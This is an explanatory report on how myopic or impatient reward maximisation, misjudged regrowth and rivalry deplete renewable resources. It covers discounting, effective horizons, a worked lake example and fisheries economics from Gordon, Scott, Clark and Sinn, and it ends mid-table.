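# Myopic reward maximisation and the depletion of shared resources

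## What a myopic agent is, and why it empties a lake

A myopic agent takes whatever action brings the largest immediate reward and ignores everything that comes after. The agent may be a person, a firm, a country or a computer program. In many tasks this does no harm, because today's choice doesn't change tomorrow's options. But when a resource grows back, as fish, timber and grass do, the size of the next harvest depends on how much was left after the last one. A myopic agent puts no value on what it leaves, so it has no reason to leave anything, and it may use up a resource that would have yielded more in total if it had held back.

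That argument is simple and, within limits, correct. But resources also run down for other reasons, with much the same results. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the United Nations agency that tracks the world's fisheries, counted 37.6% of the fish stocks it assessed as overfished in its 2026 report, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether the fishers were impatient, misinformed or too numerous. Manuel Barange, who directs the FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that the biggest problem is insufficient management, which could be true in any of these cases.

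### Stock and regrowth

The stock is the amount of a resource present at a given time, and regrowth is the amount it adds in one period. Regrowth depends on how much stock the harvest leaves. It is zero in an empty sea and in one that already holds all the fish it can support, and it peaks at some stock size in between. A harvester who keeps the stock at that size and takes exactly the regrowth gets the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest that regrowth can replace period after period.

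The textbook model of regrowth is the logistic model, which the biologist Milner Schaefer applied to fisheries in 1954. *Maximum Sustainable Yield* (Tsikliras and Froese, 2019) gives yearly regrowth as r·B·(1 − B/K), where B is the stock, K is the most the habitat can carry, and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. The curve is symmetric and peaks at B = K/2, where regrowth is rK/4. Another common model puts the peak at 37% of K. Overexploitation is harvesting that pushes the stock below the size at which regrowth is greatest, and depletion is the extreme case, where the stock no longer recovers. The FAO uses a lower threshold and counts a stock as overfished once it falls below 80% of the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield, according to Down To Earth's *UNOC3* (2025).

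Many such stocks are common-pool resources, which means that many people can draw on them, it is hard to keep people out, and each unit one user takes is lost to the others. If one person had the exclusive right to fish, the stock's biology would be the same, but that person would not have to compete with other users for the catch.

All the calculations below use one small lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double by the next month, up to that cap. If 50 tons are left, the lake refills to 100, so a catch of 50 tons a month can continue indefinitely. Leaving 60 tons still gives only 100 the next month, while leaving 40 gives 80. The maximum sustainable yield is therefore 50 tons a month. The growth rule comes from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which uses it in a simulation with language models, but the calculations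 are this report's own.

### Reward, discounting and horizon

Reward is the number an agent receives at each step and tries to make as large as possible. On the lake, a step is a month and the reward is the month's catch in tons. These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, but they apply equally well to a human fisher.

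An agent that cares about more than one step needs a way to add rewards up. The usual one is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … = Σ γᵗ·rₜ

Here rₜ is the reward t steps from now. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. At γ = 0.9, a ton next month counts as 0.9 tons, a ton in two months as 0.81, and a ton in a year as 0.28. At γ = 0, only r₀ counts, and the agent is myopic in the strict sense. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, uses "myopic" for this case. It also notes that myopia would be harmless if actions affected only the immediate reward, because an agent could then maximise the whole sum by maximising each term separately. In the lake, actions also affect later rewards.

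One reason to discount future rewards is mathematical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that with bounded rewards and γ below 1, the sum stays finite even if the task never ends. People are also impatient, and the future is uncertain. A low γ can reflect that uncertainty rather than a character flaw. For example, a fisher who cares about next year as much as today, but has a one-in-ten chance each month of losing the licence for good, should weigh later catches as if γ were 0.9.

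Economists usually write the same preference as an interest rate, the discount rate δ, with γ = 1/(1+δ). A rate of 5% a year gives γ ≈ 0.952 for a step of one year, or about 0.996 for a step of one month. Sutton and Barto call γ itself the "discount rate", but here the term means δ, and a higher δ means a lower γ and a less patient agent.

An agent's horizon is the number of steps it takes into account, including the current one. A myopic agent has a horizon of one. Discounting has no sharp cutoff, since the weights on later rewards shrink without ever reaching zero, but a rule of thumb puts the effective horizon at 1/(1−γ) steps, where γ is the discount factor. This is because a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1−γ), the same as that many undiscounted rewards. The effective horizon is therefore 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Hutter (2006), in *General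 Discounting versus Average Reward*, also gives a shorter measure, the number of steps after which half of the total weight remains, which is ln 2 / ln(1/γ). At γ = 0.95, the first measure gives 20 steps and the second about 13.5.

Some writers use "myopic" more loosely, for any horizon too short for the task. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) describes agents with γ = 0.9 to 0.95 as "effectively myopic" on problems where a good decision takes several observations, because the discount weights shrink too much before the observations lead to reward. The effect disappeared at γ = 0.99. This usage is reasonable, but it makes myopia depend on the task as well as the agent, and it helps to keep the strict meaning when discussing the lake.

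### The lake with one user

A single user with γ = 0 who starts with a full lake takes all 100 tons, because that is the largest possible immediate catch. This leaves no fish to double, so every later catch is zero. A user who takes 50 tons a month has the same total catch by the second month and a larger one from the third.

Taking 50 tons a month forever is worth 50/(1−γ), and taking everything at once is worth 100, so sparing the lake is better when γ exceeds 0.5. The same threshold applies to a single ton. If left in the lake, it becomes two tons next month, which are worth 2γ today, and that is more than one ton taken now when γ exceeds 0.5. Leaving more than 50 tons gains nothing, because the cap stops the doubling. Economists use the term "user cost" for the present value of the future income lost by harvesting one more unit now. Here it is 2γ tons, and for a myopic agent it is zero.

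The threshold is equivalent to a discount rate of 100% a month, which is very high because the lake grows so fast. An agent can cross it without being fully myopic. A user at γ = 0.45 gives next month's catch nearly half the weight of this month's and still takes all 100 tons, so an observer who saw only the catch could not tell this user from one at γ = 0.

Sudden switches like this are common in small decision problems. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one in which the best choice also flips at γ = 0.5, and another in which one branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. That branch is worth 50γ − 50γ², and only agents with a moderate γ choose it, because very impatient agents heavily discount the 50 and for very patient agents the later loss nearly cancels it. More patience therefore does not always push a choice in one direction, although it does on the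 lake.

### Failures that look like short-sightedness

Suppose somebody takes 100 tons from the full lake. One explanation, as described above, is that they know the lake would refill but give later catches too little weight or none.

A user may also empty the lake because they do not know how the resource responds to fishing. Someone with γ = 0.99 who believes that the lake refills to 100 tons every month, whatever the catch, will take all 100 and expect to do so again. Someone equally patient may make the opposite mistake and believe that the fish never grow back, like ore in a mine. This person will also take all 100, because with γ below 1 a ton today is worth more than the same ton later.

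This kind of ignorance is hard to cure by observation, because getting the informative observations damages the stock. Tsikliras and Froese report the criticism that nobody can determine a stock's maximum sustainable yield until the fishery has gone well past it. Knowledge of the trade does not seem to be enough either. *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* describes an experiment in which 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, each managed a simulated fish stock alone, with exclusive rights. They built up 60% too much capacity on average and drew the stock down to 15% below its best level, probably because they misjudged the feedback between their decisions and the fish, the paper suggests. The stock was still some way from depletion, but competition could not have caused the decline.

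An agent that looks impatient may also be making sensible use of poor information. *POMRL* (2022) studies agents that plan with a model of the world estimated from limited data. Far-off predictions from a bad model are mostly error, so an agent with few samples can do better by planning with a lower γ than the one used to evaluate its results. The best planning horizon lengthens as the data improve.

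The remaining explanation is that each user receives only a share of what it spares. Suppose five users split each month's fish evenly. If one user leaves a ton in the lake, it grows to two tons, and that user gets 0.4 tons back. No value of γ makes this worthwhile, even for a user who knows the lake perfectly.

These explanations imply different responses to a change in conditions. The misinformed user starts to leave fish behind after learning the growth rule. The user who was getting 0.4 tons back because of rivals gets two once the rivals are gone. A user at γ = 0 keeps taking 100 in both cases, and would act differently only if the current month's reward changed, for example through a payment for fish still in the water.

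### The lake with several users

The even split assumes that nobody's behaviour depends on the state of the lake, which makes restraint look hopeless. But shared resources can last if users hold back for as long as there is something left to preserve. The lake can be modelled as a Markov game, in which several agents act at each step and their joint actions determine both the rewards and the next state.

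Let N users each take 50/N tons a month, which adds up to the sustainable 50, until someone grabs the rest. Consider one user who is deciding whether to be that someone. Restraint pays 50/N every month and is worth (50/N)/(1−γ). In the month of a grab the other N−1 users still take their usual shares, which leaves

100 − (N−1)·50/N = 50 + 50/N

tons for the grabber, and nothing afterwards for anybody. Restraint is at least as good as grabbing when

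(50/N)/(1−γ) ≥ 50 + 50/N.

Multiplying both sides by N/50 gives 1/(1−γ) ≥ N + 1, so γ ≥ N/(N+1). By the rule of thumb, each user needs an effective horizon of at least N + 1 months.

| Users | Monthly share (tons) | One-off grab (tons) | Lowest γ for restraint | Effective horizon needed (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 60 | 0.83 | 6 |
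| 50 | 1 | 51 | 0.98 | 51 |

More users shrink the monthly share much faster than they shrink the grab, and that is why the threshold climbs.

Rivalry raises the patience needed to preserve the lake from γ = 0.5 for a single owner to γ = N/(N+1) for N users. With five users and γ = 0.7, ten tons a month for ever is worth 33 tons to each user. If all five try to take everything, they split the lake and get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards, so they would all prefer restraint. But a user who tries to take everything while the others hold back gets 60 tons, so the lake is emptied, even though a single owner with the same γ would preserve it.

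The condition is also only a minimum, because it assumes that the others hold back. If they take everything, they also catch whatever one user leaves behind that month, and no fish remain to double. A user who expects this gives up fish by holding back and gains nothing later, whether γ is 0.5 or 0.999. The expectation that everyone will take everything is therefore self-confirming however patient the users are. When γ is above N/(N+1), the expectation that everyone will hold back is self-confirming too.

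For this lake, what users expect of each other probably matters more than their impatience. At an ordinary interest rate of 5% a year, which gives a monthly γ of about 0.996, the formula allows restraint among as many as 245 users. They would be patient enough to hold back, but the formula does not cover whether they would trust each other to do the same.

### Looking ahead and discounting are different things

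A short horizon and a low discount factor lead to different catches on the lake.

A sole user who plans over two months, this one and the next, without discounting, and makes a new plan every month, has a receding horizon, meaning one that moves forward with time. Taking everything now yields 100 tons over the two months, while taking 50 now and everything next month yields 50 + 100 = 150. So the user takes 50, intending to empty the lake next month. By then the lake is full again and the same calculation applies, so the user takes 50 again. The user postpones emptying the lake in this way every month, so it is never emptied. By the rule of thumb, a two-month horizon corresponds to γ = 0.5, where a discounting user is indifferent between sparing the lake and emptying it.

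A user whose licence runs out after twelve months, and who cares about nothing later, takes 50 tons in each of the first eleven months and 100 in the twelfth, for a total of 650. For most of the year this user looks much further ahead than the two-month planner, but still empties the lake at the end. Emptying the resource in the known final round of a simulation is therefore not a sign of myopia, because it is the best play for an agent that counts only reward inside the simulation.

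Hutter points out that an agent with a receding horizon can keep changing its mind. In one of his examples, an agent receives nothing until it first chooses a certain action, and then receives a single reward that is slightly larger the longer it has waited. With a two-step horizon, waiting one more step always looks better than acting now, so the agent waits for ever and receives nothing. In the lake, the same procrastination saves the fish. Discounting with a constant γ avoids the inconsistency, because a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.

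Slower growth requires a longer horizon. Suppose the fish left behind double only after d months. An undiscounted planner gains from sparing them only if its horizon exceeds d months. With d = 6, a six-month horizon covers this month and the next five, so the new fish come one month too late. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) calls the smallest look-ahead that guarantees optimal choices the "effective planning window". For a discounting user, the condition becomes 2γᵈ > 1. A delay of six months raises the sole user's threshold for γ from 0.5 to 0.89, and a delay of a year raises it to 0.94. A resource that doubles is therefore worth sparing when the doubling comes before Hutter's half-weight horizon, the point at which the weight of a reward has dropped by half.

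### Hardin's pasture

Hardin (1968) made a different argument, the best-known one about ruined resources, in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. He imagined a pasture that anyone may use. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain, while all the herders share the damage to the grass. Each herder therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture fails, though Hardin allowed that war, poaching and disease might keep the numbers down for centuries first. He was describing open access, in which anyone may harvest and no user takes account of the harm to the others. He later said that the title should have included the word "unregulated".

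Hardin's argument concerns rivalry, so it needs several herders, but none of them has to be short-sighted. It fails with a single herder, because the gain and the damage then fall on the same person. By contrast, a single user empties the lake if γ is below 0.5. Patience and the number of users interact, as the formula shows (with a hundred users, even γ = 0.99 is slightly too low to preserve the lake), but either short-sightedness or rivalry can deplete a resource without the other.

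Later writing on the commons has often treated the two as one. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom (1999) lists among the core assumptions of policy analysis that resource users are "norm-free maximizers of immediate gains" who will not cooperate. This assumption combines claims about time preference, norms and cooperation, any of which could be false while the others hold. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues examined the claim about cooperation. They challenged Hardin's view that users of common-pool resources are caught in an inevitable process, and asked which conditions favour sustainable use. On the lake, the answer depends on what users expect of each other. Those expectations matter only if users are patient enough for restraint to be worth something to them, so they never matter to a user at γ = 0.

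## A fishery with one owner: discounting, extinction and the brake of rising costs

A sole owner of a fish stock has no rivals, so the owner gets the benefit of every fish left in the water. On the small lake, such an owner spares the fish whenever γ is above 0.5. Unlike on the small lake, regrowth in real fisheries tapers off gradually as the stock fills its habitat, so even mild impatience lowers the stock a little. Catching fish also costs money, usually more when fish are scarce, so even an owner who gives the future no weight may not fish the stock to extinction.

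### Open access and the owner who looks one season ahead

The standard economic model of a fishery starts from open access, where anyone may fish. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced most overexploitation to the fact that "the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent". Rent here means income beyond the cost of boats, fuel and labour. A large stock does produce rent at first, because boats fill their holds quickly. That profit attracts more boats, which thin the stock and reduce each boat's catch. Boats keep arriving until the average one only covers its costs, a point economists call bionomic equilibrium.

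In an invented fishery, the habitat holds at most K = 1,000 tons, fish sell for $1,000 a ton, and catching a ton costs $200,000/x, where x is the stock in tons. This cost formula follows if a day's catch is proportional to the stock, so that halving the stock doubles the time it takes to catch a ton. A ton costs $200 to catch when the stock is 1,000 tons, $400 at 500 tons, and $1,000, the full sale price, at 200 tons. New boats therefore stop coming only when 200 tons are left. If regrowth is logistic, yearly profit is greatest with the stock at 600 tons, halfway between 200 and 1,000. That is above the 500 tons that give the maximum sustainable yield, because the extra fish make every ton cheaper to catch. This most profitable level is usually called maximum economic yield.

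Gordon's static model compares stock sizes that a fleet could hold for ever and leaves out how much an owner minds waiting. Gordon contrasted the ruinous open fishery with a well-run one, which sole ownership could bring about. A year later Scott (1955), in *The Fishery*, replied that the outcome under a sole owner depends on how far ahead that owner looks. An owner who cares only about the current season keeps fishing as long as another ton sells for more than it costs to catch. An open fleet stops at the same point, so the owner also ends up at 200 tons. The economist Gordon Munro, a former student of Scott's, set out the argument in *Tribute to Anthony Scott on the Fiftieth Anniversary* (2005), written for NAAFE, an association of fisheries economists. Munro added that Gordon accepted Scott's conclusion and restated it in 1956.

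A property right alone does not conserve a fish stock. An owner who looks past this season also counts user cost, the future profit lost by catching a ton now. Scott's rule is to fish until the profit on the last ton equals its user cost. For a myopic owner, whose discount rate is infinite, user cost is zero, so the owner fishes until the last ton yields no profit. User cost is also close to zero for each boat in an open fishery, because the other boats would catch most of the fish it spared. An observer could not tell from the final stock whether the fishery had been open or had a myopic owner.

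The two outcomes match exactly only if boats don't get in each other's way. If they do, even a sole owner who places no value on future catches may keep the tenth boat in port because it lowers the catch of the other nine, while ten independent skippers have no reason to do so.

### How much an owner leaves when fishing is free

It helps to set costs aside for a moment and look at regrowth alone. Logistic growth is

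F(x) = r·x·(1 − x/K),

and its slope, F′(x) = r(1 − 2x/K), is the extra regrowth per year from leaving one more ton. The slope is close to r in a nearly empty sea, falls to zero at K/2, and is negative above that.

Consider an owner deciding about a single ton. If the owner takes it now, it is worth one ton. If the owner leaves it, there will be 1 + F′(x) tons in its place next year, and these are worth (1 + F′(x))/(1 + δ) tons today. Leaving it is better when F′(x) is greater than δ, and taking it is better when F′(x) is smaller. The owner therefore brings the stock to the size where

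F′(x) = δ, which gives x* = (K/2)(1 − δ/r).

The stock is an investment whose return is new fish, and the owner keeps only as much of it as yields at least the going rate of return.

Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009), in *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, reach the same formula, with x as the stock left after each harvest, by working backwards from a final year. In the final year the owner takes everything. In the year before, the owner compares one ton now with 1 + F′(x) tons a year later, as above. The same comparison applies in every earlier year, so the best stock to leave is the same in every year but the last.

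At a discount rate of 5%, an owner whose fish have r = 0.5 keeps a stock of 0.45K, or 450 of the 1,000 tons. The yearly catch is then 124 tons, just below the sustainable maximum of 125. For a slower-growing species with r = 0.10, the same owner keeps only K/4, or 250 tons, and catches 19 tons a year instead of a possible 25. Cutting the stock from 500 tons to 250 permanently lowers the catch by about 6 tons a year, but selling those 250 tons and investing the proceeds at 5% earns the equivalent of 12.5 tons a year. Once δ reaches r, the formula gives a stock of zero. Even a nearly depleted stock, which grows at the fastest percentage rate, then earns no more than invested money, so the owner sells all the fish. Choices' *Correcting the Whimsies of US Fisheries Policy* calls this the "iron law of the discount rate".

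The owner of the lake kept either the full 50 tons or none. On the logistic curve, the return on spared fish falls smoothly as the stock grows, so an owner with no harvesting costs and any positive discount rate keeps the stock below K/2, which is overexploitation by definition. Extinction requires a higher discount rate, but one still far from myopic. With r = 0.10, an owner at δ = 0.10 has γ ≈ 0.91 and an effective horizon of eleven years, yet leaves no fish.

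### Clark and the case for extinction

Economists did not expect this. According to *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (Munro and Sumaila, 2015), a 1962 study of Pacific halibut by Crutchfield and Zellner had concluded that a private owner would never push a stock below the level of maximum sustainable yield, however high the owner's discount rate. If that were true, private ownership would be a simple remedy for overfishing.

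Colin Clark, a mathematician, contradicted this in 1971. In two 1973 articles, in *Science* and the *Journal of Political Economy*, he went further and showed that, under certain conditions, a rational sole owner would deliberately fish a stock to the brink of extinction. Munro and Sumaila call this "the ultimate in asset stripping". The articles caused a stir, but most fisheries economists treated the result as a theoretical curiosity. When Clark and Munro first submitted their 1975 paper, which recast the whole subject as a problem of investment, a leading economics journal scornfully rejected it.

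The simple condition for extinction, δ above r, applies when fishing costs nothing. Clark also gave a stricter condition that allows for costs. If the last fish would still sell for more than it costs to catch, extinction is optimal whenever δ exceeds 2r.

The factor of two arises because a larger stock benefits its owner in two ways. It regrows more, which gives a return of at most r a year on each ton left in the sea, and it makes fishing cheaper. Suppose the cost per ton, c(x), rises more and more steeply as the stock x thins, but reaches only c(0), below the price p, as the stock approaches zero. One more ton in the sea then lowers the cost per ton by at most (c(0) − c(x))/x. The yearly catch, F(x), is at most r·x, so the total saving is at most r·(c(0) − c(x)) a year. Leaving the ton means forgoing a profit of p − c(x), which is larger than c(0) − c(x), so the return from cheaper fishing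 is below r. The total return is therefore below 2r, and an owner who can earn more than 2r elsewhere does better by catching and selling the whole stock, whatever its size.

For a species with r = 0.05, that means a discount rate above 10%. Between 5% and 10%, the answer depends on the details of the costs.

In the model, a government with the same discount rate and costs as a private owner would also fish the species out. Munro and Sumaila give two reasons to expect a government to hold back where a company would not. Its discount rate is probably lower, and it can count existence value, which is what people would pay for the species to survive whether or not anyone catches it. A private owner cannot easily collect that money and so has little reason to take it into account.

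In the model, the owner reaches the best stock level by fishing at full capacity when the stock is above it and closing the fishery completely when the stock is below it, until the stock recovers. A patient owner who buys a depleted stock should therefore catch nothing for a while. An observer who looked only at the current catch could mistake this owner for a conservationist with no interest in money.

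### When scarce fish cost more to catch

Most fleets do face rising costs as the stock thins, and this changes what impatience can do. With costs included, the owner's rule becomes

d/dx [(p − c(x))·F(x)] = δ·(p − c(x)).

The left side is the yearly profit that one more ton in the sea adds, through both regrowth and cheaper fishing. The right side is the yearly interest on the profit from catching that ton now. In the invented fishery this works out as

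r·(1.2 − x/500) = δ·(1 − 200/x).

As δ grows without limit, the two sides can be equal only if 1 − 200/x shrinks towards zero, so the stock falls towards 200 tons but not below it.

| Discount rate | Stock kept if fishing is free (tons) | Stock kept with rising costs (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 600 |
| one tenth of r | 450 | 568 |
| half of r | 250 | 459 |
| equal to r | 0 | 370 |
| twice r | 0 | 290 |
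| ten times r | 0 | 217 |
| infinite (a myopic owner) | 0 | 200 |

If fishing costs nothing, an owner with δ = r fishes the stock to extinction. If costs rise as the stock shrinks, the same owner keeps 370 tons, and a completely myopic one keeps 200. The myopic owner considers only immediate profit, and stops there because catching the 201st ton earns a few dollars but catching the 199th would lose a few. At 200 tons, the stock is overexploited but not depleted. It still regrows at 64% of its maximum rate, so catches can continue indefinitely, but the profit disappears because each ton now costs as much to land as it sells for.

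But this protection weakens as the cost of fishing falls relative to the price of fish. If the fish become a delicacy and sell for $5,000 a ton, the stopping point drops from 200 tons to 40. Cheaper fuel or better sonar also lowers it.

Rising costs give some species very little protection. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, gives the Peruvian anchovy as an example. Such fish gather in dense schools, and a boat that finds a school can fill its nets even if few remain, so labour may stay productive down to the last catch. Cost then hardly depends on the stock, and the rule moves back towards F′(x) = δ.

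Sinn mentions another exception that may matter more. Some populations cannot recover once they fall below a certain size, perhaps because the survivors can't find mates. If that size were 300 tons in the invented fishery, a myopic owner would still fish the stock down to 200 tons before stopping, and the remaining fish would then die out.

### The dispute over actual fisheries

The strength of the brake in practice became openly disputed in 2007, when Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn estimated the most profitable stock for four fisheries in *Economics of Overexploitation Revisited*, discounting future profits. According to the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), these were two tuna stocks in the western and central Pacific, and Australia's northern tiger prawn and orange roughy. In all four, the most profitable stock was larger than the one that gives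 the maximum sustainable yield. The orange roughy result is especially significant because the fish lives long and grows slowly, so the iron law would imply liquidating the stock. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn accepted that profit-seeking could deplete a stock in theory, but argued that it often favours more fish at reasonable discount rates and the prices and costs of the time. They proposed using part of the higher later profits to compensate fishers while stocks rebuild.

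Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010) were not convinced. In *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, they wrote that the old fears about private owners and extinction were "regrettably, not baseless", and that one would have to establish the limits fishery by fishery. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn answered in a comment under the same title that even with a very low growth rate and a much higher discount rate, the most profitable stock may still be larger than the one with the greatest regrowth. In *Maximum economic yield*, Grafton, Kompas and colleagues (2010) found the economic target sustainable and profitable over a wide range of conditions, in tests that included discount rates above the growth rate.

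In the invented fishery, where the stock regrows fastest at 500 tons, suppose fishing stops being profitable at 200 tons. The owner then lets the stock fall below 500 tons once δ exceeds a third of r, which supports Clark's worry. If the species is expensive to find and fishing stops being profitable at 400 tons, the owner keeps more than 500 tons until δ reaches twice r. If it stops being profitable at 500 tons or above, the owner never takes the stock below 500 tons, whatever the discount rate. The two camps could therefore apply the same equation to different fish and reach opposite conclusions about overexploitation.

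Extinction is a separate matter, and here the argument turned on the catch function, the formula that relates a fleet's catch to its effort and to the stock:

h = q·E^α·x^β

Here h is the catch, E is the effort (boats, crews and days at sea combined), and q is a constant for how easy the fish are to catch. The exponent β measures how strongly the catch depends on the density of the stock. At β = 1, half the fish means half the catch for the same effort, and at β = 0 density makes no difference. The exponent α measures how the catch responds to extra effort. When α is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the catch, because boats crowd each other. Grafton and his co-authors objected that Clark had kept α at 1, while their own estimates had let both exponents vary.

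Clark replied, according to Munro and Sumaila, that this makes matters worse for the fish. Extinction is never optimal if α + β exceeds 1, whatever the discount rate, but some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes it optimal if α + β is 1 or less. Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn's own estimates of α and β for the fishery they discussed in their comment added up to exactly 1.

The sum α + β matters because it determines how the cost of fishing per dollar of revenue changes as the stock shrinks. To drive a stock to zero, the fleet has to outpace regrowth, so it must keep taking at least some fixed share of the stock each year. The effort needed for this is proportional to x^((1−β)/α), while the revenue is proportional to x, so the cost per dollar of revenue varies as x^((1−α−β)/α). When α + β is above 1, this grows without limit as x shrinks, and at some point outpacing regrowth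 loses money. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.8, for example, taking a given share of a stock costs about 16 times as much per dollar of fish once the stock is a hundredth of its former size. With α = β = 0.5, the cost per dollar doesn't change, so if outpacing regrowth is profitable at first, it stays profitable however small the stock becomes.

Crowding endangers the fish because it hinders only large fleets, and a small fleet is enough to catch a small remaining stock. The last fish are then cheaper to catch than they would be if α were 1.

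Sinn had made much the same point in 1982, in reply to an article by Vernon Smith. Smith concluded that harvesting a slow-growing species to extinction could be best for society. His catch function had constant returns (α + β = 1 in the notation above), so doubling both the fishers and the fish would exactly double the catch. Sinn objected that this assumption comes from the economics of factories, where two identical factories make twice the output of one. If fishers and fish both double in the same ocean, the fish live closer together, so each fisher catches more and the total catch more than doubles. When Sinn changed only this assumption in Smith's model, extinction was never optimal.

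Sinn's argument is persuasive for fish scattered over open water but weak for fish that school. Beyond that, data probably cannot fully settle the dispute, because it depends on how costs change as stocks approach zero, and most catch records come from much larger stocks. The finding about the four fisheries is evidence that ordinary discount rates don't justify overfishing there, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen at an extreme discount rate or after a steep rise in price.

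### When the outcome depends on the starting stock

In all these models, the price per ton stays the same however much the owner lands. In practice, a large catch usually lowers the price, freezers fill up, and beyond some point landing more fish brings in nothing. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* (Cropper, Lee and Pannu, 1979) studies an owner whose benefits diminish in this way. Extinction is then optimal when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, but only if the initial stock is small, since a large enough stock can survive even an infinite interest rate.

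Suppose the lake's sole user is strictly myopic but can sell only 40 tons a month. Starting from a full lake of 100 tons, the user takes 40 and leaves 60, which refill the lake by the next month, and this continues forever. Starting from 60 tons, the same user takes 40 and leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the user then takes them all. The dividing line is 80 tons, where the 40 left behind double to 80 again. Only the starting stock differs between the two cases, not the user's patience or the biology. The market is too small to absorb a large stock at once, so as long as regrowth keeps up with sales, a greedy user and a restrained one catch the same amount.

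Even a patient owner may fish a species to extinction if the starting stock is low enough. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considered species that die out below a minimum population. When the stock is only slightly above that minimum, it grows so slowly that it would take a very long time to support a profitable fishery. Catching the remaining fish now is then worth more than waiting, however low the discount rate, provided that catching some of them is still profitable once the stock is below the minimum. This holds even if the cost of catching the last fish is infinite. Cropper points out that open access may have reduced the stock to that level. A patient owner who then takes over such a fishery may therefore find it most profitable to fish the species to extinction.

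In *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Non-Concave Production*, Olson and Roy proved that conserving a resource can be optimal even if the discount rate exceeds the resource's growth rate at every stock size, as long as a larger stock raises the owner's returns strongly enough. In their numerical example, the stock grows by 10% a year when very small and by up to about 30% at medium size. At a discount rate of 10%, the owner never drives it to extinction, and starts with a moratorium if the stock is low. At 45%, the owner wipes out a small stock and conserves a large one. At 47%, the owner wipes out both small and large stocks and conserves only those in between. In this example, a bigger stock lowers the value of leaving more for the future, so an owner with plenty of fish leaves so few that wiping them out becomes optimal.

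In these models, a myopic owner leaves the stock no larger than a farsighted one would. Olson and Roy list as a known result that myopic agents overexploit a resource relative to the optimum. The discount rate alone is a poor guide to whether any of the stock survives, which also depends on costs, the market and the starting stock.

### Groundwater, where ignoring the future can cost little

The best-known case of nearly harmless myopia is groundwater pumping. In 1980 Micha Gisser and David Sánchez used the Pecos Basin in New Mexico to compare farmers who pumped whatever amount was profitable that year with a planner who chose how much to pump in every year to maximise present value. The results were almost the same when the aquifer was large relative to the pumping.

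Unlike a fish stock, an aquifer refills at about the same rate whether it is full or half empty, so the slope F′(x) is roughly zero and sparing a unit brings no extra units later. The only gain is a slightly higher water table, which makes later pumping cheaper. If one extra unit pumped now raises the cost of every later unit by k, and the users pump w units a year, the user cost is about k·w/δ. If k is a thousandth of a cent, w is 100 and δ is 5%, the user cost is two cents, and a farmer who ignores it pumps almost exactly as much as a perfect planner would. In an aquifer with a hundredth of the area, the same unit would lower the water table a hundred times as far, and the user cost would be two dollars.

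Later economists found larger gains from planning where demand for water grows or where the aquifer is small or nearly dry, as one would expect from the formula. The result also applies poorly to fish, because a spared fish has offspring, so its user cost can be large even in a very large sea.

A regulator can correct for an ignored user cost by charging it as a tax on each unit taken, and the designer of an AI agent can do something similar by subtracting it from the reward. Both need to know the user cost, which requires knowing how the resource regrows.

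### Sole owners who misjudge regrowth

All the owners described so far know the growth curve exactly. Real people often misjudge it, which probably explains why the sole owners in Erling Moxnes's experiment, *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, built too many boats and overfished. Each began with an unfished simulated stock. Moxnes noted that the excess boats and the tough quotas that followed resembled what had happened in Norwegian fisheries in recent decades, which people usually attribute to the commons problem.

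Misleading early catches seem a more likely explanation for the extra boats than impatience. A boat costs money now and earns it back over years, so an owner who cared only about the present would be unlikely to buy one. But an unfished stock holds many years' worth of accumulated fish, and the first boats catch far more than regrowth can replace. Someone who adds boats for as long as catches are good discovers the limit only after passing it. *Challenges for sustainability* (2023) calls this the "wait and see" heuristic and blames it for both overinvestment and depletion. In its laboratory experiment, advance expert advice helped people conserve, but most of the benefit disappeared when someone else gave them misleading advice in favour of waiting. An owner with γ = 0 would have no use for advice about next year's fish, so the improvement suggests that these people cared about the future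 but had misjudged it.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes (1996) asked people to set reindeer quotas for a district where overgrazing had already stripped most of the lichen. All of them allowed too many animals. Moxnes attributed this to static thinking, in which participants treated the state of the pasture as if it depended only on the size of the current herd. It also depends on how much lichen is left to grow back.

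The experiment by Hey and colleagues shows that people who misunderstand regrowth can take too little rather than too much. On a computer, 121 people in Bari and Tilburg each managed a private stock for up to 100 rounds. The stock started at its maximum of 1,000 units and followed the logistic curve with r = 1.5. Harvesting was free, and the instructions didn't mention fish, in case sympathy for them affected people's choices. The experimenters set the discount rate at zero and paid everyone at the end of a session of about an hour, so a unit taken in round 3 was worth as much as one taken in round 93. The best plan was to take 500 units in the first round, 375 in each round after that, and everything left in the last, for a total of 38,125.

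The amount people knew varied. Some could look up how the stock would respond to any harvest. Some saw the exact size of the stock, while the others saw a figure that could be off by up to 25%.

| What participants knew | Participants | Average share of the best total | Took too much / too little |
|---|---|---|---|
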